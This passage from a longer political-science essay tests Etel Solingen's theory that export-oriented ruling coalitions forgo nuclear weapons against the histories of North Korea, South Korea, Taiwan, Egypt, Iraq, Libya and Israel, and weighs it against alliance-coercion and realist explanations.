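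The early history of North Korea's program is important to Solingen because the country had powerful protectors. The Soviet Union and China both signed defense treaties with it in 1961, and Chinese troops had already fought for it in the Korean War. Its scientists began training at a Soviet-led research institute in 1956, and a Soviet-supplied research reactor started up at Yongbyon in 1965. Solingen dates the regime's search for nuclear weapons to the 1950s, long before the Soviet collapse gave it reason to fear abandonment. If protection were enough to remove the desire for a bomb, North Korea should not have wanted one.

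That early date is questionable because many countries trained nuclear scientists and ran research reactors at the time without seeking weapons. The Yongbyon reactor that later supplied plutonium for bombs began operating in 1986. This was still before the Soviet collapse, so her point about timing still holds, but the gap is a few years instead of decades.

A more serious objection is that Kim may never have trusted his protectors. In 1962 the Soviet Union, already quarreling openly with China, withdrew its missiles from Cuba under American pressure. The United States kept nuclear weapons in South Korea from 1958 to 1991. Kim had at least as much reason as de Gaulle to doubt that an ally would sacrifice its own cities to defend his. His position worsened when the Soviet Union established relations with South Korea in 1990 and China did so in 1992. Trade on favorable terms with the Soviet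 Union ended, and a famine followed in the mid-1990s.

The Kims did experiment with foreign trade and investment. In the early 1970s North Korea bought factories from Japan and Western Europe on credit, then defaulted within a few years. A 1984 joint-venture law attracted mainly Koreans living in Japan. A free-trade zone founded in 1991 at Rajin-Sonbong, near the Chinese and Russian borders, drew few investors. The most successful of these ventures was the Kaesong industrial park, which opened in 2004 just north of the border with South Korea. At its peak, South Korean firms employed more than 50,000 North Koreans there.

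Kaesong shows why exports don't always create a liberalizing coalition. South Korean firms there paid wages in dollars to a North Korean state agency, which kept much of the money and gave the workers local currency and coupons. The government earned foreign exchange without creating a class of exporters who might press it to change course. Iraq's rulers similarly controlled their country's oil income.

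South Korea closed the park in February 2016, after the North's fourth nuclear test and a rocket launch. As the closure shows, North Korea's isolation is partly a result of its weapons. The UN Security Council imposed sanctions after the first test in 2006, and by the end of 2017 it had banned most of the country's main exports, including coal, seafood and textiles. North Korea's lack of trade in these years therefore cannot explain why it wanted nuclear weapons. The decades before 1990 are better evidence, since Kim adopted self-reliance well before anyone punished him for a nuclear program. Even then, he did not choose all of his isolation, because the United States had imposed an embargo during the Korean War.

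Two attempts to bargain also failed. Under the Agreed Framework of 1994, North Korea froze its plutonium production in return for fuel oil and the promise of two power reactors. The deal broke down in 2002 after the United States accused North Korea of having a secret enrichment program. At the Hanoi summit in February 2019, Kim Il Sung's grandson Kim Jong Un offered to close the facilities at Yongbyon if the main UN sanctions were lifted, and Trump refused. Solingen had suspected in 2017 that the regime never meant to exchange its weapons for economic benefits and security guarantees, though she still favored making a comprehensive offer, with tight sanctions if North Korea rejected it. The Hanoi offer is consistent with her suspicion, because Kim wanted trade on terms that left his existing weapons in place.

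North Korea carried out six nuclear tests between October 2006 and September 2017. The last probably had a yield of more than 100 kilotons, several times that of the Hiroshima bomb. A law passed in September 2022 allows the country to use nuclear weapons first, and Kim Jong Un declared its nuclear status irreversible. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated in 2025 that North Korea had assembled about fifty warheads and had enough fissile material for up to forty more.

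Solingen's theory explains this record well, but so does realism, which predicts that a weak state with a hostile superpower on its border and unreliable allies will want a deterrent. Comparing North Korea with Japan does not help to decide between the two theories, because Japan had a rich export economy, elected governments and a strong ally, and North Korea had none of these.

### What the reviewers disputed

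Jing-dong Yuan, Christopher Ford and Deepti Choubey reviewed the book in *Asia Policy* 7 (2009), published by the National Bureau of Asian Research. Yuan defended the realist view that as long as states have conflicts and unequal forces, weak states under serious threat will have strong incentives to seek nuclear weapons. Solingen replied that most such states have not done so, and listed Vietnam, Singapore, Chile, Egypt and Jordan among those that abstained without an outside guarantee. The list weakens Yuan's argument less than it seems to, because he wrote about incentives, and a state can have an incentive to build something that it cannot afford or lacks the engineers to make. Egypt is a stronger example than Jordan, which had no serious nuclear industry to give up.

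Yuan also presented domestic politics and the American alliance as competing explanations. Solingen denied that the two compete, which makes her theory hard to separate from its main rival. If the alliance is part of the domestic strategy, evidence that American protection restrained Japan no longer counts against her theory.

She was more convincing when she called Japan, South Korea and Taiwan easy cases for theories about alliances. Their alliances worked unusually well, so such theories should fit them. But she also noted that all three had strong liberalizing governments, which makes them just as easy for her own theory.

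Ford was more sympathetic to the argument, but as a former American official he was frustrated that the book gave policymakers so little help in predicting what states would do. Solingen answered that no theory in social science could offer more than probabilities, and that realism was no better. For Japan in the 1960s, strategists could use the balance of power to argue for or against building the bomb, and for or against relying on the American guarantee.

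Solingen's theory did imply one forecast that has held up. She did not expect North Korea's bomb to set off a chain reaction, and by her 2017 article neither Japan nor South Korea had built one. This counts against realists such as Kenneth Waltz, who doubted that alliances could prevent the spread of nuclear weapons, but not against those who think American guarantees are effective, since they would have made the same forecast. Choubey agreed with Solingen about guarantees, writing that their effect on nonproliferation "may be overstated".

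Ford also argued that when a government breaks its nuclear commitments, its liberalizing opponents should have to share its isolation. Solingen objected that this could ruin the people most likely to change the policy. North Korea is a difficult case for either approach because it has no organized opposition to punish or protect.

In a second review, *Divining Nuclear Intentions*, Potter and Mukhatzhanova (2008) discussed *Nuclear Logics* together with a book by Jacques Hymans, who explains nuclear decisions by how individual leaders see their nation. They ranked both books among the best work in the field but found in them "a tendency to overinterpret evidence". The risk is considerable for Solingen's argument because she often has to infer a motive from what a leader stood to gain. Governments keep nuclear files secret, and politicians rarely admit to acting for the sake of their supporters.

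### Classifying coalitions and comparing regions

In *Nuclear Logics*, Solingen judged both the coalition and the nuclear decision from the same country histories, so the two judgments are not independent. The Wilson Center's *Book Launch--Nuclear Logics*, a summary of a talk she gave on the book, lists a techno-industrial bureaucracy, nationalist myths and spending outside normal budget control as the usual features of inward-looking regimes. A large nuclear program has all of these features. A scholar who calls a government inward-looking because of its secretive atomic agency, and then uses that label to explain why it wants a bomb, counts the same fact twice.

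Tariffs, rules on foreign investment and party programs would be safer evidence. By these measures, North Korea was plainly inward-looking, while Japan was mixed, as its farm policy shows. The order of events is clearer for Japan, where Yoshida chose his strategy more than a decade before the nuclear studies of the late 1960s. It is less clear for North Korea, because Kim's first speeches on self-reliance and the first Soviet nuclear training came within about a year of each other. According to the Wilson Center, Solingen described her approach as more a rule of thumb than a theory, but one that researchers can verify.

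In *Pax Asiatica versus Bella Levantina*, Solingen (2007) defends comparing East Asia with the Middle East by the method of difference. If two cases are alike in most respects but end differently, the cause should lie in something they do not share. In the 1950s and early 1960s, she argues, both regions had colonial pasts, low incomes, authoritarian governments, weak regional institutions and little trade among neighbors. East Asia was also more divided by language and religion, which should have made cooperation harder. None of these conditions can easily explain why East Asia later became more peaceful than the Middle East.

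The article is about war, and its logic applies only loosely to the nuclear cases. Japan had been a colonial power, was already industrialized and held free elections, so it did not share the starting conditions. The regions also differed in ways directly relevant to nuclear weapons. Oil income let several Middle Eastern governments pay for large programs without taxing exporters or pleasing foreign investors. Seas separate Japan and Taiwan from their rivals, whereas Israel and Iraq share land borders with theirs. Solingen points out that the sea did not prevent earlier wars in East Asia and that South America has not remained at war despite its land borders.

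American protection is harder to set aside as an explanation. Japan and South Korea had treaties and American garrisons, while none of the five Middle Eastern states in Solingen's study had a comparable treaty. That difference could explain why American commitments brought stability to East Asia and not to the Middle East, which Solingen finds puzzling. Comparing the two regions therefore cannot separate the effect of trade from the effect of protection. Changes within a single country are more useful, because its geography and history stay the same while its government, its economy or its ally's behavior changes. South Korea and Taiwan are especially informative because both explored nuclear weapons when they were already growing through exports, then stopped under American pressure.

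## South Korea and Taiwan: economic interest or American pressure

South Korea and Taiwan were already growing through exports when they began looking for ways to make nuclear weapons, and both stopped after American officials intervened. Historians know the American side of the Korean case well. *The United States and South Korea's Nuclear Weapons Program, 1974-1976, Part I* (Burr 2017) presents declassified telegrams and reports that show what Washington knew and demanded. President Park Chung-hee's reasoning is much harder to recover. Nobody is sure what happened to his papers after his assassination in 1979, so South Korean researchers have had to interview former officials.

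### Park Chung-hee's program

Park, a general who seized power in 1961, centered his economic policy on exports, which rose from about $55 million in 1962 to more than $800 million in 1970. He relied on American troops to deter North Korea, and he sent about 50,000 soldiers to Vietnam partly because he believed the United States would keep its own forces in Korea in return. In 1970 President Nixon decided to withdraw one of the two American infantry divisions in South Korea, about 20,000 men. Park asked for a five-year delay, but the withdrawal went ahead. That August Vice President Spiro Agnew told reporters that all American troops would leave within five years.

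In the same month Park set up two weapons agencies, which began to study nuclear weapons. The secret effort became known as Project 890. Some historians date its feasibility studies to 1970 and the program itself to 1972, but a 1978 CIA report, summarized in *Park Chung Hee, the US-ROK Strategic Relationship, and the Bomb*, dates Park's authorization to late 1974. The later date may be when the studies became a program. Whether the program began in 1972 or 1974, Park acted after the troop withdrawal and with export-led growth well under way.

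To get plutonium, South Korea negotiated with the French company Saint-Gobain for a small reprocessing plant. It also wanted to buy Canadian CANDU power reactors, which run on natural uranium. American officials disliked the CANDU because used fuel could be diverted from it more easily than from a light-water reactor. Seoul asked for a Canadian research reactor as well, but Ottawa was reluctant to sell one for the same reason.

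In July 1974 the American embassy in Seoul reported only a "visceral feeling" that senior defense planners wanted to be able to produce nuclear weapons eventually. By November, Secretary of State Henry Kissinger's aides had heard that Park had told Korean journalists about his order to build atomic bombs by 1977. The aides thought 1980 was more likely. In a January 1975 study, intelligence analysts said only that South Korea could have the weapons within ten years.

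Park ratified the NPT in April 1975, in the middle of this activity. An official in the South Korean foreign ministry had told the American embassy that the intelligence service and the defense ministry opposed ratification. According to Canadian diplomats, Park agreed largely because Canada was pressing him over the CANDU sale. This pressure was market linkage of the kind Solingen describes, and it came from a country that did not protect South Korea. But Canada was withholding a reactor rather than closing its market to Korean exports. Ratification also did not rule out the French deal. The treaty allowed reprocessing under inspection, so Park could join it and still acquire most of what he needed.

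The American ambassador, Richard Sneider, had advised Washington against "pussy-footing". On 8 September 1975 he pressed the acting foreign minister, Lho Shing-yong, to cancel the plant. Lho refused, saying that the plant was for research and that Japan, which had not yet ratified the NPT, was doing the same thing. In October the South Korean ambassador in Washington argued that the plant was too small for weapons. Deputy Secretary of State Robert Ingersoll replied that in a year of uninterrupted operation it could produce 20 kilograms of plutonium, enough for about three bombs of the Nagasaki type. The ambassador called this "devastating" and admitted that Seoul might have to cancel if Washington insisted.

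In December, Sneider widened the threat by asking South Korean officials whether they were prepared to jeopardize the political and military partnership as well as American technology and financing. By then Seoul could not count on its suppliers either. A French official had told the Americans that there was little money in reprocessing sales and that France would accept a cancellation if Saint-Gobain recovered its costs. Canada was demanding a say over the reprocessing of any fuel used in its reactors. Park ended the talks with France in January 1976. According to History News Network's *Canada, France, U.S. Cooperated to Halt Seoul's Nuclear Ambitions*, strong American pressure needed Canadian and French help to succeed.

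South Korea kept working on nuclear weapons after losing the plant. In May 1976 Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld warned his South Korean counterpart that the United States would review its entire relationship with the country if the work continued. The CIA concluded that Park suspended the whole program that December, under immense American pressure. In 1977 President Carter announced that he would withdraw all American ground troops from Korea, which revived the fear that had started the program. South Korea continued to study nuclear fuel technology and tested a ballistic missile in September 1978. Some observers suspect that weapons research resumed too, though the evidence is thin. Carter shelved the withdrawal in 1979.

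*South Korea and Nuclear Weapons* (Han, 2020) reports that Chun Doo-hwan, the general who took power after Park's death, closed the institutes working on nuclear weapons and missiles in 1982. Chun had good reasons to please Washington. He had seized power by force, his troops had killed protesters in Gwangju in 1980, and an early invitation to Ronald Reagan's White House had helped him look legitimate.

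In 2004 South Korea admitted to the IAEA that its scientists had separated plutonium in 1982 and enriched uranium with lasers in 2000 without reporting it. They had produced less than a gram of plutonium and about 200 milligrams of enriched uranium, whereas a bomb takes kilograms. The government said the scientists had acted without its knowledge, and inspectors found no sign that the experiments had continued. The experiments are weak evidence that any government after Park's wanted a bomb, but they show that South Korea still had people who knew how to start work on one after the closures of 1982.

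### Taiwan's two programs

Taiwan's rulers faced a nuclear-armed enemy. The Kuomintang, the nationalist party that lost the Chinese civil war in 1949, had retreated to the island and still claimed to be the government of all China. Monteiro and Debs (2014), in *The Strategic Logic of Nuclear Proliferation*, trace Taiwan's first nuclear program to China's nuclear test of October 1964. President Chiang Kai-shek asked Lyndon Johnson to attack the Chinese program, without success. Taiwan's own program began in 1967, the year China exploded a hydrogen bomb, and accelerated after 1971, when Taiwan lost its seat at the United Nations and Nixon opened relations with Beijing. In 1974 the United States agreed to remove its nuclear weapons from the island.

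The original plan was to build a heavy-water reactor and a reprocessing plant under military control. Chiang consulted the physicist Wu Ta-you, who advised against it, partly because he thought its backers had badly underestimated the cost. Chiang let much of the work proceed under a civilian nuclear institute. Canada supplied a 40-megawatt research reactor that started up in 1973 and was similar to the one Canada had sold to India. When the United States blocked the purchase of a reprocessing plant from West Germany, Taiwanese scientists built a small reprocessing laboratory themselves.

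In September 1976, after press reports that Taiwan was secretly reprocessing fuel, Chiang's son and political heir, Chiang Ching-kuo, promised the Americans that Taiwan would not do so. Washington soon had reason to doubt him, and in 1977 it demanded that Taiwan shut down the reactor and dismantle the laboratory, threatening to end nuclear cooperation. Taiwan complied, and later restarted the reactor under closer supervision. In 1978, American officials confronted the government again over suspected enrichment research.

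The United States then withdrew much of its protection. It recognized the government in Beijing in 1979 and let its defense treaty with Taiwan lapse at the end of that year. An act of Congress provided for continued arms sales but contained no firm promise to fight, and in 1982 Washington told Beijing that it would gradually reduce those sales. Monteiro and Debs date a second Taiwanese program to 1987, when the nuclear institute began work on a new facility that could separate plutonium. Colonel Chang Hsien-yi, the institute's deputy director and a CIA informant, fled to the United States in January 1988, the month Chiang Ching-kuo died. American officials demanded that the new president, Lee Teng-hui, close the project, and within weeks Taiwan had stopped construction and permanently shut down the Canadian reactor.

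### Why governments committed to exports started at all

Solingen's theory holds that liberalizing governments see little benefit in nuclear weapons, yet South Korea and Taiwan both started nuclear programs after they had begun to liberalize. Park had been promoting exports for years before Project 890. In 1966, the year before its nuclear program began, Taiwan opened its first export-processing zone, where foreign firms could import parts and export finished goods duty-free. The theory also predicts a change of coalition before a change of nuclear policy. But Park was in power both when his program started and when he suspended it, and the Kuomintang governed Taiwan throughout, while American policy changed just before each retreat.

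Solingen accepts that American coercion was strong in the South Korean case, but asks why it worked when similar pressure failed elsewhere. She quotes Joseph Yager, an American specialist who believed that Taiwan wanted the option to build a nuclear weapon rather than the weapon itself, and who asked why its leaders "yield so readily to U.S. demands". She argues that the Kuomintang had staked its survival on growth and stability. It needed foreign investors, export markets on favorable terms, reactor technology, and large foreign currency reserves to help an isolated island get by. In South Korea, Park also depended on growth to keep order, and a bomb would have put his markets and loans at risk and turned his own supporters against him.

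This reply narrows the theory. Before India's test in 1974, Park and Chiang Kai-shek had little reason to expect severe penalties. By 1976 American officials had stated them explicitly. As in the worked example, an export-led economy makes a government vulnerable to threats, but someone still has to make them. Neither country's history gives much support to the stronger claim that liberalizing governments want to end their nuclear weapons programs anyway.

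A comparison with Pakistan gives Solingen's theory some support. In the mid-1970s France was negotiating to sell reprocessing plants to both South Korea and Pakistan, and the United States worked to stop both sales. Neither country got its plant, but Pakistan turned to enrichment and eventually built a bomb. Its government had nationalized much of industry and had few exporters to protect, as her theory would predict. But Pakistan also had no American garrison, while the United States still had about 40,000 troops in South Korea and could threaten to withdraw them, so the comparison fits the alliance explanation just as well.

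It is also not clear that Taiwan yielded readily. Washington doubted Chiang Ching-kuo's promise within months and had to intervene again in 1977, 1978 and 1988. South Korea turned down the first American demand and kept its weapons program for most of a year after giving up the French plant. Both governments avoided an open break with Washington but tried to keep what they could of their programs, as if they wanted a nuclear option and feared being caught with one.

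A defender of the theory could question how liberalizing Park was. In October 1972 he suspended the constitution and gave himself almost unlimited power. In January 1973 he announced a drive to build steel, chemical and heavy engineering industries, supported by cheap state credit and protection from imports, and intended partly for making arms. That looks more like the policy of an inward-looking coalition, and it coincides with Project 890. Chun's government, which closed the institutes, was also cutting back state credit and easing controls on imports. But Park suspended the nuclear weapons program in 1976, when the heavy industry drive was at full strength, and he had always meant those industries to export. Reclassifying his government as inward-looking therefore explains why the program began and why Chun closed the institutes, but not why Park suspended the program in 1976.

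Solingen also argues that Park's economic strategy explains why South Korea chose an alliance over the self-reliance that North Korea preached. But South Korea signed its defense treaty with the United States in 1953, when Syngman Rhee was still in power and his government relied on American aid and import substitution. Taiwan signed its treaty in 1954, several years before its turn to exports. Both alliances arose from war and the fear of invasion. Export growth may have given later leaders more reason to value them, but that is a weaker claim than Solingen's.

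### How an ally can coerce

The usual alliance explanation is that a protected state does not need a bomb. Gerzhoy (2015), in *Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint*, argues from West Germany's experience that protection may not be enough and the stronger ally may also have to threaten to leave. Miller (2016), in *Article Review 50*, explains that a state in danger can never be certain its protector will still be there in twenty years, so it has reason to want both a guarantee and its own weapons. Twelve of the twenty-seven states under American protection during the Cold War explored or pursued a bomb. To stop such a state, the protector threatens to abandon it if it continues and promises to stay if it stops. The threat works when the weaker state depends heavily on its protector's armed forces.

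South Korea fits this account closely. Park had a defense treaty with the United States, and American troops and nuclear weapons were stationed in his country, but he started a nuclear weapons program when some of the troops left. Washington then used both parts of Gerzhoy's formula, reassurance and warnings. Defense Secretary James Schlesinger publicly confirmed in June 1975 that American nuclear weapons were in South Korea, and he met Park in Seoul in August. The warnings from Sneider and Rumsfeld followed.

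Threatening to abandon a government that wants the bomb because it expects abandonment strengthens its reason for building one. This may be why American officials also talked about reactors and loans, which they could withhold without weakening South Korea's defenses. Miller also notes that Gerzhoy does not say exactly how much reassurance must accompany the threat, or explain why a government that could foresee the coercion would start a program. It might hope to keep the work secret or to bargain it away. Miller, who has also studied American nonproliferation sanctions statistically, suggests that the United States had no firm reputation for punishing such programs until the 1970s, which would help explain why Park and Chiang took the risk.

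Debs and Monteiro's *Nuclear Politics* (2016) offers a broader theory that covers rivals as well as allies. They argue that a state acquires nuclear weapons only if it has both the willingness and the opportunity. It is willing when the added security is worth more than the program costs. It has the opportunity when its enemies would consider a preventive attack worse than living with its bomb. Whether a state meets both conditions depends on how serious the threat is, how strong its conventional forces are compared with its enemies', and how reliably an ally protects it.

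A state with weak conventional forces would gain most from a bomb, but its enemies can attack with few losses before the bomb is ready, while a strong state is hard to attack but has less need of nuclear weapons. An ally's protection makes a bomb less necessary but also shields the program from attack. From this Debs and Monteiro conclude that a state can acquire nuclear weapons if it is either strong and under serious threat, or threatened and protected by an ally that can deter an attack on the program but is too unreliable to remove the wish for a bomb.

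The theory also implies that a protector can coerce a weak ally with what Debs and Monteiro call sticks, because that ally could not safely finish a bomb alone. A strong ally could carry on without help, so the protector has to offer it carrots such as more troops, weapons or firmer promises. Debs and Monteiro cite Taiwan as a case in which threats of abandonment worked. South Korea, which was probably weaker than the North in the mid-1970s, also fits this pattern. According to the theory, both governments began their weapons programs because they doubted American protection and stopped because they risked losing what remained of it.

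They criticize Solingen for allowing too many exceptions. *Nuclear Logics* concedes that an outward-looking government may still want nuclear weapons if an inward-looking neighbor is seeking them, yet South Korea did not build any after North Korea's test in 2006. They also complain that her theory cannot explain why some inward-looking governments, such as Pakistan's, got the bomb while others, such as Libya's, never did. This second complaint is less damaging, because her theory is about which governments seek the bomb, and a government can seek one without having engineers good enough to build it.

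Debs and Monteiro's theory is also somewhat flexible. An unreliable ally can lead a state to seek nuclear weapons or, by threatening to leave, make it stop trying. Predicting which will happen requires knowing beforehand how much protection is enough to shield a weapons program but too little to reassure the government running it. Debs and Monteiro also count sanctions, inspections and limits on nuclear supplies as sticks, and treat the threat to withdraw support as what makes these measures work. By that definition, a case in which a government gives way because it needs a loan or a reactor still counts as a success for a security theory.

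### Dependence on the United States or on world markets

Sneider's warning about technology, financing and partnership drew on two kinds of dependence. South Korea depended on the US government for troops, arms, reactors and much of its credit. It also depended on thousands of foreign buyers, banks and investors, who might be scared off by a nuclear program whatever Washington did. Solingen's theory depends on the second kind, or at least on exporters and their bankers being the people who felt the threat. If dependence on the US government explains why South Korea gave in, a protected and closed economy with an American garrison would have given in as well.

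Economic interest and American pressure overlapped in practice. The United States bought roughly 30 percent of South Korea's exports in 1975 and more than 40 percent of Taiwan's in 1987. It was also the main supplier of nuclear power. By the mid-1980s six American-built reactors generated about half of Taiwan's electricity, so an end to nuclear cooperation would have hurt the island's export factories even if no foreign customer had canceled an order.

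The recorded threats point mostly to dependence on the American government. With South Korea, American officials discussed fuel for the Kori power reactors, private nuclear commerce, and the political and security relationship. With Taiwan, they threatened to withhold nuclear cooperation. A government can grant or withhold all of these, and none involves tariffs on consumer exports such as shirts or radios. Canada's part in South Korea's NPT ratification is the best evidence that pressure could come from elsewhere, though Canada too was acting as a reactor supplier and coordinating with Washington.

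Records of the arguments inside each government would be better evidence. Solingen's account would be much stronger if they showed trade ministers and bankers warning Park that Japanese lenders or European buyers would abandon the country. If his advisers spoke only of troops, arms and reactor fuel, the records would favor the alliance explanation. Little evidence of these arguments survives. In Seoul, the intelligence service and defense ministry opposed the NPT, as a coalition theorist would expect, but no comparable record shows exporters campaigning for it. In Taiwan, the best-known opponent of the program was a physicist rather than an exporter or banker.

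The timing of Taiwan's retreats in 1977 and 1988 offers another test. Between them, the United States ended its defense treaty with Taiwan, while the island's exports grew to more than five times their 1977 value. If Taiwan had complied only because it depended on the United States militarily, it should have been harder to coerce in 1988. It gave way at least as quickly, which favors the economic explanation. But Taiwan still had no other major source of advanced weapons, its new president was not yet secure in office, and Chang's defection had left the president little to hide.

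South Korea under Carter is a second case of this kind. Its exports passed $10 billion in 1977, the year Carter announced the withdrawal of American troops. The announcement set off a public argument in South Korea over whether the country needed its own bomb. It should have made little difference if concern for world markets had already settled the nuclear question. Park did not restart the full program, which fits Solingen's argument, but he was still bargaining with Washington over the troops, and that also gave him a reason to hold back.

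## The Middle East: Egypt, Iraq, Israel, Libya and Iran

The United States could threaten to withdraw its troops from South Korea, but it had no comparable hold over Egypt, Iraq, Israel, Libya or Iran. Researchers can therefore study economic strategy in these countries without having to account for an American garrison. According to the Wilson Center, Solingen found that in Iran, Libya and Iraq a turn toward self-sufficiency often came before the attempt to get nuclear weapons.

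Three of the five states depended on oil, and all five fought wars with neighbors. Solingen reports that military spending in the Middle East averaged 17.3 percent of national income in 1985, compared with 5.4 percent worldwide. She attributes this spending to rulers' strategies for staying in power, while a realist would answer that the states needed their armies to fight real wars.

### Egypt's economic opening

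Gamal Abdel Nasser led Egypt from 1954 until his death in 1970. He nationalized the Suez Canal in 1956 and the banks and most large industry in 1961, and relied on state employees, subsidized workers and the army for support. His government bought a small Soviet research reactor that started up in 1961. After Israel's reactor near Dimona became public in December 1960, Nasser promised that Egypt would get nuclear weapons, whatever it took, if Israel did. Egyptian officials looked for help abroad, but the country never built a plant that could produce fissile material in quantity.

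Nasser's successor, Anwar Sadat, announced an economic opening, or *infitah*, in 1974. He wanted foreign capital and Western technology, and he won the backing of business groups, technocrats and the middlemen who handled trade with foreign firms. That year Egypt joined Iran in proposing a nuclear-weapon-free zone for the Middle East. It was also ready to accept inspections of all its nuclear activities in return for American reactors. Solingen calls the timing "quite suggestive". She adds that pro-Soviet politicians and writers from Nasser's circle kept arguing for nuclear weapons, as her theory would lead one to expect of the losing coalition.

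Egypt's retreat from nuclear weapons began before its economic opening. It signed the NPT in 1968, while Nasser was still president, and its defeat by Israel the year before had left little money for a nuclear program. The proposed nuclear-weapon-free zone is also weak evidence of restraint. Egypt had no bomb to give up and Israel probably did, so a government that cared only about security would have made the same proposal.

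Egypt's ratification of the NPT in February 1981 is better evidence, since it bound Egypt whether or not Israel disarmed. But by then Sadat had signed a peace treaty with Israel and was receiving large amounts of American aid, so he had security reasons to ratify as well as economic ones. Solingen argues that the economic opening helped persuade him to make peace. Egypt's foreign debt had grown from $1.64 billion in 1970 to $10 billion in 1978, and he needed creditors. She acknowledges that the political scientist Shibley Telhami reads Sadat's motives differently. The opening probably made Egypt's restraint more durable, but is hard to credit with the original decision.

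Sadat also had to deal with Egyptians who wanted to match Israel. Solingen (1995), in *Domestic Aspects of Strategic Postures*, points out that Israel's silence about its arsenal helped him. While the weapons remained unconfirmed, he could say that Israel was able to make a bomb but did not have one. Iraq and Libya, the Arab governments that insisted most forcefully that Israel already had nuclear weapons, also made the largest efforts to get them. Their certainty may have prompted those efforts, but a leader who already wants a bomb also has an obvious reason to insist that his enemy has one.

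### Iraq and the effect of oil income

The Ba'ath Party took power in Iraq in 1968 and nationalized the main foreign oil company in 1972. When the price of oil roughly quadrupled in 1973 and 1974, the government could pay for factories, welfare, a large army and a nuclear program at the same time. In 1975 Saddam Hussein, already the regime's strongest figure, settled a border dispute with the shah of Iran. Later that year Iraq agreed to buy a research reactor from France. The program is therefore hard to explain by the rivalry with Iran, which had just eased, although Israel remained an enemy.

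Israeli aircraft destroyed the French-built reactor in June 1981. Iraq, then at war with Iran, responded by building secret enrichment plants. The government experimented with private enterprise in the late 1980s, selling some state farms and factories, but the nuclear work continued. Solingen suggests that managers of state firms, protected industries and their workers prevented deeper reform. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Saddam ordered a crash program to make one bomb. Defeat in the Gulf War and the inspections that followed ended the effort in 1991. American investigators found after the 2003 invasion that he had not restarted it.

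Iraq fits Solingen's theory well because it had a closed economy and a sustained nuclear weapons program. It also fits the security explanation, because Saddam had two dangerous rivals, one of which he had attacked. Iraq is more useful for showing that large exports don't necessarily create people like the shirt maker who fears losing her American customers. Iraq exported a lot of oil, but an oil industry employs few people, and the state controlled the income.

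This makes it hard to classify oil states. In 1994 Solingen counted the ruling coalitions of the Gulf's oil exporters as liberalizing, since they wanted good relations with foreign markets and banks, but treated Iraq as close to a pure inward-looking case, though it too depended on oil exports. Telling them apart requires looking at how much room each government left for private business and foreign investors. Solingen also noted that radical religious movements, even those hostile to the world economy, would need oil exports if they came to power, because they had promised their followers welfare as well as holy war.

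Oil can also make an inward-looking government more vulnerable. In the earlier worked example, only outward-looking supporters felt the loss of foreign markets, but when oil pays for soldiers' wages, clerics' stipends and cheap bread, an embargo hurts everyone. Suppose the government whose support is only 20 percent outward-looking has an even chance of losing $10 billion in oil income, treating the example's units as billions of dollars. The expected loss to the whole coalition is 5.0, slightly more than the nationalist gain of 4.8, so this government would give up the bomb. If the chance of an embargo is only 10 percent, the expected loss is 1.0 and the government continues its weapons program. A low probability was realistic for most of these years, because an oil embargo would have raised fuel prices in the countries that could impose it.

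### Libya's renunciation in 2003

Muammar Gaddafi seized power in 1969, nationalized much of the oil industry and, in the late 1970s, abolished most private trade. He reportedly tried to buy a bomb from China soon after taking over. Libya joined the NPT in 1975 but kept seeking weapons technology. Up to this point, Libya's record fits Solingen's theory.

In 1992 the UN Security Council restricted Libya's air travel and arms purchases because Gaddafi would not hand over two suspects in the bombing of an American airliner over the Scottish town of Lockerbie. A year later it also restricted imports of some oil equipment. The United States already had its own embargo. With oil prices low for much of the 1990s, Gaddafi began to seek to rejoin the world economy. He handed over the suspects in 1999, and in June 2003 he declared the public sector a failure and appointed a reform-minded economist,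 Shukri Ghanem, as prime minister. On 19 December 2003 Libya announced that it would give up its nuclear and chemical weapons programs.

Fear of an American attack could also explain Gaddafi's decision. Libyan envoys approached British intelligence in March 2003, just before the invasion of Iraq. In October Western governments intercepted a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya. American soldiers captured Saddam six days before Gaddafi's announcement. However, Martin Indyk, who took part in secret talks with Libya for the Clinton administration, later wrote that the Libyans had offered in 1999 to discuss their weapons programs. The invasion may have hastened a decision that Gaddafi was already considering for economic reasons.

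From 1997, while Gaddafi was trying to get sanctions lifted and attract foreign oil companies, Libya acquired centrifuges and, later, a bomb design from the smuggling network of the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan. This complicates both explanations. If Gaddafi saw little value in a bomb once he wanted investment, he had no reason to spend money on one. He may have wanted a bargaining chip, or not made up his mind. The program was also far from producing a weapon, with much of the equipment still in crates, so he gave up less than the announcement implied.

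*Sanctions, Statecraft, and Nuclear Proliferation*, edited by Solingen (2012), examined how outside rewards and penalties affected politics in Libya, Iraq, Iran and North Korea. In an interview about the book, published under the same title by the University of California's Institute on Global Conflict and Cooperation (IGCC, 2012), Solingen treated Libya in 2003 as evidence that even a closed dictatorship can respond to the right mix of rewards and penalties. But when foreign governments tried to influence Gaddafi again in 2011, they wanted him to leave power, and he had nothing to gain by agreeing. NATO aircraft then helped rebels overthrow him, and the rebels killed him that October, an outcome that other governments with nuclear programs could consider when making their own decisions.

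### Israel: an open economy with a nuclear arsenal

Israel's nuclear program began under a government the theory would classify as largely inward-looking. David Ben-Gurion, prime minister for most of the years from 1948 to 1963, believed in a strong state, and his governments protected industry and owned much of it. France agreed to supply the Dimona reactor in 1957. Solingen describes how Ben-Gurion raised private money for the project and kept it from the parliamentary committees on security and finance. Six of the seven members of Israel's Atomic Energy Commission had resigned by 1957, reportedly because they opposed nuclear weapons or feared the program would leave basic research short of resources.

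*Between Dimona and Washington*, a book summary from Tel Aviv's Institute for National Security Studies, gives the security explanation. Ben-Gurion led a small country whose neighbors refused to recognize it, barely a decade after the Holocaust, and he was convinced that only a nuclear deterrent could guarantee its existence. Solingen accepts that this was his purpose, but argues that other Israeli leaders shared his fear and opposed an Israeli bomb because they expected it to lead to an Arab one.

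The theory fits Levi Eshkol best. He succeeded Ben-Gurion in 1963, having been finance minister, and with Pinhas Sapir he designed Israel's first steps toward export-led growth and foreign investment. He was skeptical of nuclear spending, and in 1966 he replaced the scientist who had led the program. The United States agreed to sell Israel conventional weapons, which historians often interpret as given in exchange for his restraint. Solingen suggests that the sale also helped Eshkol argue at home for a policy he already preferred.

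But Eshkol did not stop the program. By most historical accounts, Israeli engineers assembled the country's first usable nuclear devices in the weeks before the June 1967 war, while he was prime minister. His government also resisted full international inspection of Dimona. Successive governments kept the nuclear strategy, according to INSS, and none has given it up since. Meanwhile, Israel signed a free-trade agreement with the United States in 1985, cut inflation and tariffs, built a large technology export industry and in 2010 joined the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, whose members are mostly rich market economies. Outside experts estimate that Israel has about ninety nuclear warheads.

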